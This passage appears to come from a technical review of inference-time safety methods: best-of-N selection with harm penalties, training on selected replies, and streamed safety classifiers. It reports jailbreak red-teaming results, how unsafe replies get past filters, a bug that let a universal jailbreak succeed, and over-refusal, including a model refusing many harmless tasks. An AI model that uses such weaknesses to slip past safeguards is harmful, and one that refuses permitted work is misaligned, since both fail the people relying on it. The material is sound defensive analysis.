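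Surprisingly, choosing from ten candidates didn't help the Safe RLHF model. If 64% of its replies are safe and its failures are independent, at least one of ten will almost always be safe. Either its failures cluster on certain prompts, or the harm estimates didn't identify the safe candidates. Of the 80 replies chosen for that model, 32 were helpful but unsafe.

Pandit and colleagues achieved the improvement in training by holding the weight of the harm penalty constant and replacing Safe RLHF's harm model, which learned partly from comparisons, with a classifier trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Either change alone raised the share of safe replies to between 70% and 75%, and together they raised it to 93.6%. Of 466 safe replies from a test set, the older harm model wrongly flagged 422, while the new kind of classifier flagged 22. As explained earlier, scores learned from comparisons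 are poorly suited to a fixed threshold.

### What "certifiable" guarantees

Suppose helpfulness runs from 0 to R, and the penalty weight λ is at least R/ε for some small margin ε. If at least one candidate is within the harm limit d, best-of-N can't choose one whose estimated harm exceeds d + ε. Such a candidate would lose more than R points and score below zero, while a candidate within the limit scores at least zero.

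In the example, helpfulness runs from 0 to 10, so a margin of 0.05 requires λ = 200. At λ = 10, the margin is 1, which covers the whole harm scale and so guarantees nothing. Pandit and colleagues also allow negative helpfulness scores, which would require λ to be twice as large for the same margin. In training, a penalty as large as λ = 30 brought every reply under the limit but made many of them much less helpful.

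The proof covers only estimated harm, so it doesn't rule out actual harm when the estimate is wrong. If the classifier gave C a harm score of 0.30 instead of 0.90, C would be selected at any λ, and a hard veto would let it through too. Of 1,000 replies from CS-RLHF, the classifier passed 898 as safe, but human experts judged 56 of those (6%) unsafe. The guarantee also doesn't apply when every candidate is over the limit, which is most likely during a successful attack.

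*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof with a similar limitation. Its search method tracks a budget of estimated harm while the model writes, and heavily penalises any continuation that uses up the budget. "Almost surely" means with a probability approaching one, but only according to the harm estimate the operator supplies. In the paper's tests, 91.04% of replies were safe with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% were safe with Beaver-7B-v3, which had been trained for safety.

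### Unsafe replies that pass a hard veto

A hard veto can fail when the filter makes mistakes, because the ranker may prefer the unsafe replies that get through. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) tested this with 256 replies from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the replies, a reward model ranked those that passed, and a separate classifier judged the top-ranked reply. The replies and the filter stayed the same while the ranker and the number of candidates varied. The rates below exclude cases in which no candidate passed.

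| Ranker | Unsafe, 1 candidate | Unsafe, 256 candidates | Cases with a safe candidate available, at 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 5.3% |

The last column counts cases in which an unsafe reply outranked a safe one that had also passed the filter. With Beaver, these account for nearly all the unsafe replies shown at 256 candidates. Beaver was trained to score helpfulness separately from harm, so it probably gives higher scores to replies that comply with harmful requests. As the number of candidates grew, Beaver's scores for the chosen replies rose, but the scores from GPT-5 mini, which marked down unsafe and unresponsive replies, fell.

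The earlier calculations assumed that ranking didn't take safety into account, so extra candidates didn't change the unsafe share among replies that pass. These results show that the share can rise or fall. Wachi and colleagues also tried a version of the cautious selection method from the last section. It limited the increase with Beaver but did worse than ordinary ranking with Skywork (8.7% unsafe versus 6.8%).

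### Helpfulness and needless refusals

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured helpfulness and harmlessness on the same 1,024 prompts. Their ranker scores each candidate by r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the estimated harm, so any estimated harm lowers the score, even when the reply is well within an acceptable limit. To set λ, the system samples replies to a small set of prompts and searches for the value at which average estimated harm just meets a chosen budget. Because the budget applies to the average, individual replies can still exceed it.

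For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the search selected λ = 0.6. Automatic scoring models rated the replies chosen at this setting as much less harmful than those ranked by helpfulness alone. Raising λ to 2 reduced helpfulness and added little safety. Best-of-N at λ = 0.6 was more helpful than the model trained with SafeDPO and about as harmless, but the model trained with Safe RLHF had the best overall balance. The generator had only general instruction training, so the experiment shows that selection can partly replace safety training, but not how much it adds to a model that already has such training.

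Ratings from a second judge, GPT-4o mini, barely differed between settings of λ. Chittepu and colleagues argue that it treats helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. Alternatively, the scoring models may share flaws with the rankers, which were trained on data published by the same research group. The study has no human ratings, which could have settled the question.

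Pandit and colleagues tested for needless refusals with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. People judged that CS-RLHF handled 225 of them properly and the Safe RLHF model 221, so the safer training didn't make the model refuse more often. But this test used single replies. Wachi and colleagues used adversarial prompts in their main experiments, and Chittepu and colleagues didn't count needless refusals separately.

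Selection could greatly raise or lower the rate of needless refusals. As with the evasive replies in Anthropic's study, a ranker that favours refusals would select them far more often than single-pass generation produces them, while one that ranks them last would almost never select one.

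## Deployed assistants: trained-in selection, output classifiers and parallel attempts

Most of the experiments described so far chose among candidates while the user waited, but developers of current assistants describe other methods. They train the model on selected replies so that its first reply is better, run a classifier that can stop a single reply midway, or run several attempts at once. The evidence is strongest for classifiers. On a sample of attacks against one Claude model, safety training lowered the attacks' success rate from about 16% to 14%, and adding classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

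### Training on the best of N

Best-of-N needs extra computation for every message, but a developer can do the sampling and selection during training instead. For each of many prompts, the generator writes N candidates and a reward model picks the best one. The developer then fine-tunes the generator on the winners, after which it writes only one reply per message. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Llama 2 (2023) as an example. LaMDA's generator also learned from selected replies, but those came from existing dialogue rather than from the generator itself.

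Sessa and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted a model whose single reply is as likely to be good as the one best-of-N picks. If a reply beats a share u of the generator's replies, best-of-N shows it N × u^(N−1) times as often as the generator writes it, by the earlier formula. With four candidates, a reply that beats 90% of the others appears 2.9 times as often as the generator writes it. One that beats half of them appears half as often, and one that beats only 10% almost disappears.

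Ordinary reinforcement learning would reach the same result with a particular reward. As Liu and colleagues explain, such training usually maximises

average reward − τ × KL divergence from the original generator

where τ sets how strongly training discourages drift. Best-of-N is the solution when the reward is log u and τ is 1/(N − 1), or 1/15 for 16 candidates. The logarithm makes avoiding bad replies more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 50th adds 1.6 to the reward, while moving from the 50th to the 90th adds only 0.6.

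This reward depends on a reply's rank, so a reply that scores far above the others gets no more reward than one that scores slightly above them. Sessa and colleagues suspect that this makes the method harder to exploit. But it would offer little protection against a reply that the reward model wrongly ranks first.

BOND combines two training signals, which Sessa and colleagues weight equally. The first is fine-tuning on the replies that best-of-N selects, which teaches the model to cover every kind of reply best-of-N might select but can make its replies too varied. The second penalises the model for generating replies that best-of-N would rarely select, which can narrow it to a few kinds of reply.

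BOND also avoids drawing large sets of candidates. Taking the best of two replies, each already the best of two, is the same as taking the best of four. Four rounds of this imitate best-of-16, and ten rounds imitate best-of-1,024. In the practical version, J-BOND, a slowly updated copy of the model writes two replies to each prompt and the model writes one. The model learns to imitate the better of the copy's two replies, and gets a penalty if its own reply scores below both.

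A training step with 128 prompts therefore needs 384 replies. If training took 10,000 steps (an invented number), it would generate 3.84 million replies, about as many as best-of-16 would add while answering 256,000 messages. Updating the weights takes additional compute, but an assistant with many users would soon save more compute than its training used.

### A single trained reply against true best-of-N

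On a summarisation task, BOND brought the model's distribution of replies closer to the best-of-8 distribution. With the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, Google's open-weight model, J-BOND reached a higher reward for the same drift than a standard reinforcement learning method did at any of four settings. Google used J-BOND to fine-tune Gemma 1.1 and several related models. Sessa and colleagues don't report a preference test comparing the trained model's single reply with a true best-of-N choice.

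The earlier citation and question-answering experiments are closer comparisons, although they used different training methods. In SelfCite, one citation from the trained model scored about the same as the best of ten from the untrained one. In GopherCite, a single answer after reinforcement learning scored 19 points below the best of 64 on Natural Questions. Training can teach a model to write better answers, but a single answer still relies on one web page, while GopherCite's candidates drew on several.

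Training also makes over-optimisation harder to undo. An operator who finds that 64 candidates give worse replies than 16 can change the number, but with a trained model they have to retrain it or go back to an earlier version. Sessa and colleagues acknowledge that imitating best-of-N with too large an N eventually causes over-optimisation. Their reward curves kept rising, but they trained the model on the same kind of score, so the curves can't rule out over-optimisation.

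### Stopping a reply midway

BlenderBot's safety layer checked a complete draft before the user saw anything. Current assistants usually stream their replies, showing the words as the model writes them, so a check at the end would come too late. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's solution, which uses one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply. Both screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main aim is to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that get past a model's safeguards on most requests in a field.

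The training data starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and restricted content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. The developers add translations, paraphrases, machine-written attacks and a large pool of ordinary conversations. When the policy changes, they can edit the list and generate new data, whereas BlenderBot's and Sparrow's developers had to pay people to provoke the bot again.

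After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the threshold were 0.80 and the estimates after the first four tokens were 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.85, the system would stop the reply at the fourth token. In training, each token gets the same label as the whole reply. The developers gradually replace the current estimate with the highest one so far during training, because a single estimate above the threshold ends the reply when the classifier is in use.

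The system can't take back words that the user has already read, so a late stop is a partial failure. During testing, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. One apparently successful universal jailbreak turned out to depend on that error.

### Results against attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody submitted one that got reasonably detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

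Sharma and colleagues then ran a 10% sample of the attackers' prompts through several versions of the same system:

| Version | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The last three rows add one safeguard at a time, and the classifiers account for nearly all of the improvement. This result probably understates the value of safety training in ordinary use, because people wrote these prompts to get around it. The starting rate is low because many attackers had reworded their questions so much that even a model with no safeguards gave little harmful detail.

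For a more practical version, the researchers used smaller classifiers and greatly expanded the list of permitted content. The success rate of automated attacks involving chemical weapons fell from 86% with safety training alone to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, whereas writing one extra candidate nearly doubles it.

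### Making the check cheaper

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the user's message, as BlenderBot's best classifier did. The new classifier required more computation, so they looked for ways to use it less often.

The developers first put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small one checks every message and passes about 10% of traffic to the large one, which makes the decision. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per message and the small one uses a third of that, the average is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. A false alarm from the small classifier only triggers a second check, so the developers can make it very sensitive without annoying users.

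They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the generator's internal activations, the numbers it has already computed while writing the reply. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. LaMDA saved computation in a similar way by scoring replies with the network that wrote them. Training averages the probe's output over 16 tokens to prevent one odd token from triggering it.

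In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they miss fewer attacks than either alone.

A high-risk vulnerability in the table is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

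| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the improvement in safety is less certain. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

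The final refusal rate, one query in 2,000, comes from a month-long trial that Anthropic ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of needless refusals is lower. But the classifiers cover only weapons, a much narrower range of harm than LaMDA's safety objectives cover.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar design. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, classifiers monitor the model's activations in high-risk uses. If they detect a possible problem, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm therefore delays the reply briefly instead of blocking it.

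OpenAI also scans all conversations in two stages. A fast classifier looks for biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics and passes what it finds to a reasoning model that can block the reply. On deliberately difficult examples, the system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. These figures don't show how many harmless replies it blocked. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expects to find more.

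### What the user gets instead

BlenderBot replaced a blocked reply with a fixed one, but a blocked request to Anthropic's Fable models can go to another model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable, the version open to everyone, as the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards. When a classifier blocks a Fable request in Anthropic's apps, the system normally reruns it on a less capable Opus model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The system notifies the user and keeps the conversation on Opus until the user switches back.

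A harmless question can still get a proper answer this way, while a harmful one goes to a model that is less able to help with it and has its own safeguards. Asking the same model for another candidate would probably work less well, because a message that has produced one bad reply often produces more.

Not every blocked request gets a second answer. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are refused outright, and if a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses. Developers who use Anthropic's API must set up the fallback themselves. If a reply is blocked partway through, the customer pays for the part already written and for any Opus reply that follows.

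At launch in June 2026, the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That limit is far above the rate in the weapons trial, where refusing 0.05% of queries would affect only about 1% of sessions even if each session contained 20 queries. Fable's classifiers cover more subjects, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The same post reports that a new classifier blocked one known attack method in over 99% of cases, but flagged harmless coding requests more often.

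In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The safeguards on Fable 5.1, which followed in September, produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says they were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

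Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, comparing them shows how much the safeguards reduce quality. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Cybersecurity safeguards caused the drop, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

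Refusal rates are also much higher than the average in some fields. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments. The evaluator Vals AI found that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published one score that included the Opus answers, which is closer to what a user gets, and another that counted every refusal as a failure, which measures how much of the work Fable itself can do.

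### Several attempts at once

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes GPT-5 Thinking Pro as the GPT-5 Thinking model with a setting that uses parallel computation. The description doesn't specify whether the system picks one finished attempt, merges several or does something else, so it isn't evidence of re-ranking.

OpenAI didn't repeat its safety tests with the parallel setting, because it considered the ordinary model's results a good indication. That may be right, but selection can change safety even when the generator stays the same. In the earlier experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, selection made unsafe replies rarer with one ranker and more common with another. Without knowing how GPT-5 Thinking Pro produces its answer, outsiders can't predict whether its error rate would rise or fall.

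GPT-5.6's "ultra" option coordinates four agents in parallel by default. OpenAI's release text, reposted by Tabbit, compares it with a single agent on three benchmarks covering web research, security and command-line work. OpenAI says that ultra uses more tokens but can produce stronger results sooner on difficult tasks. The agents might divide a task between them. Their outputs would then not be candidates, and a gain over one agent could come from doing more work in the same time, without any selection.

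Published results also don't always show how much computation a system used. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI paper lists benchmark results for three GPT-5.6 Pro models. The paper gives average token use for the standard models, such as about 33,200 tokens for the largest at its highest setting, but not for the Pro runs, so readers can't tell how much extra computation went into the Pro scores.

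Google has been more explicit about selection, but it didn't say in its 2024 overview of the Gemini app how much better the top-ranked draft was than a single reply.

### Cost, delay and rejected replies

The table compares these arrangements with ordinary best-of-16.

| Arrangement | Extra computation per message | Delay | If the reply is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | About 15 more replies, plus ranking | The user waits for all candidates and the ranker | The system can show another candidate |
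| Training on selected replies | None after training | None | There is no other candidate to show |
| Classifier on a streamed reply | 23.7% in Sharma and colleagues' system, and much less in later ones | Usually small, with a pause for suspicious replies in OpenAI's system | The reply stops, and another model may answer |
| Four parallel agents | About four times as much if each agent does as much work as one | Shorter on difficult tasks, according to OpenAI | Not disclosed |

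The streamed classifier takes little compute, partly because it does less than a ranker. It can stop a dangerous reply, but it can't replace a dull or mistaken one with a better one. Training on selected replies can improve ordinary answers but offers no protection when a particular reply goes wrong, so the two methods work well together. OpenAI uses both safety training and classifiers for GPT-5.6, and tests the trained model without the classifiers to check that its replies are safe enough.
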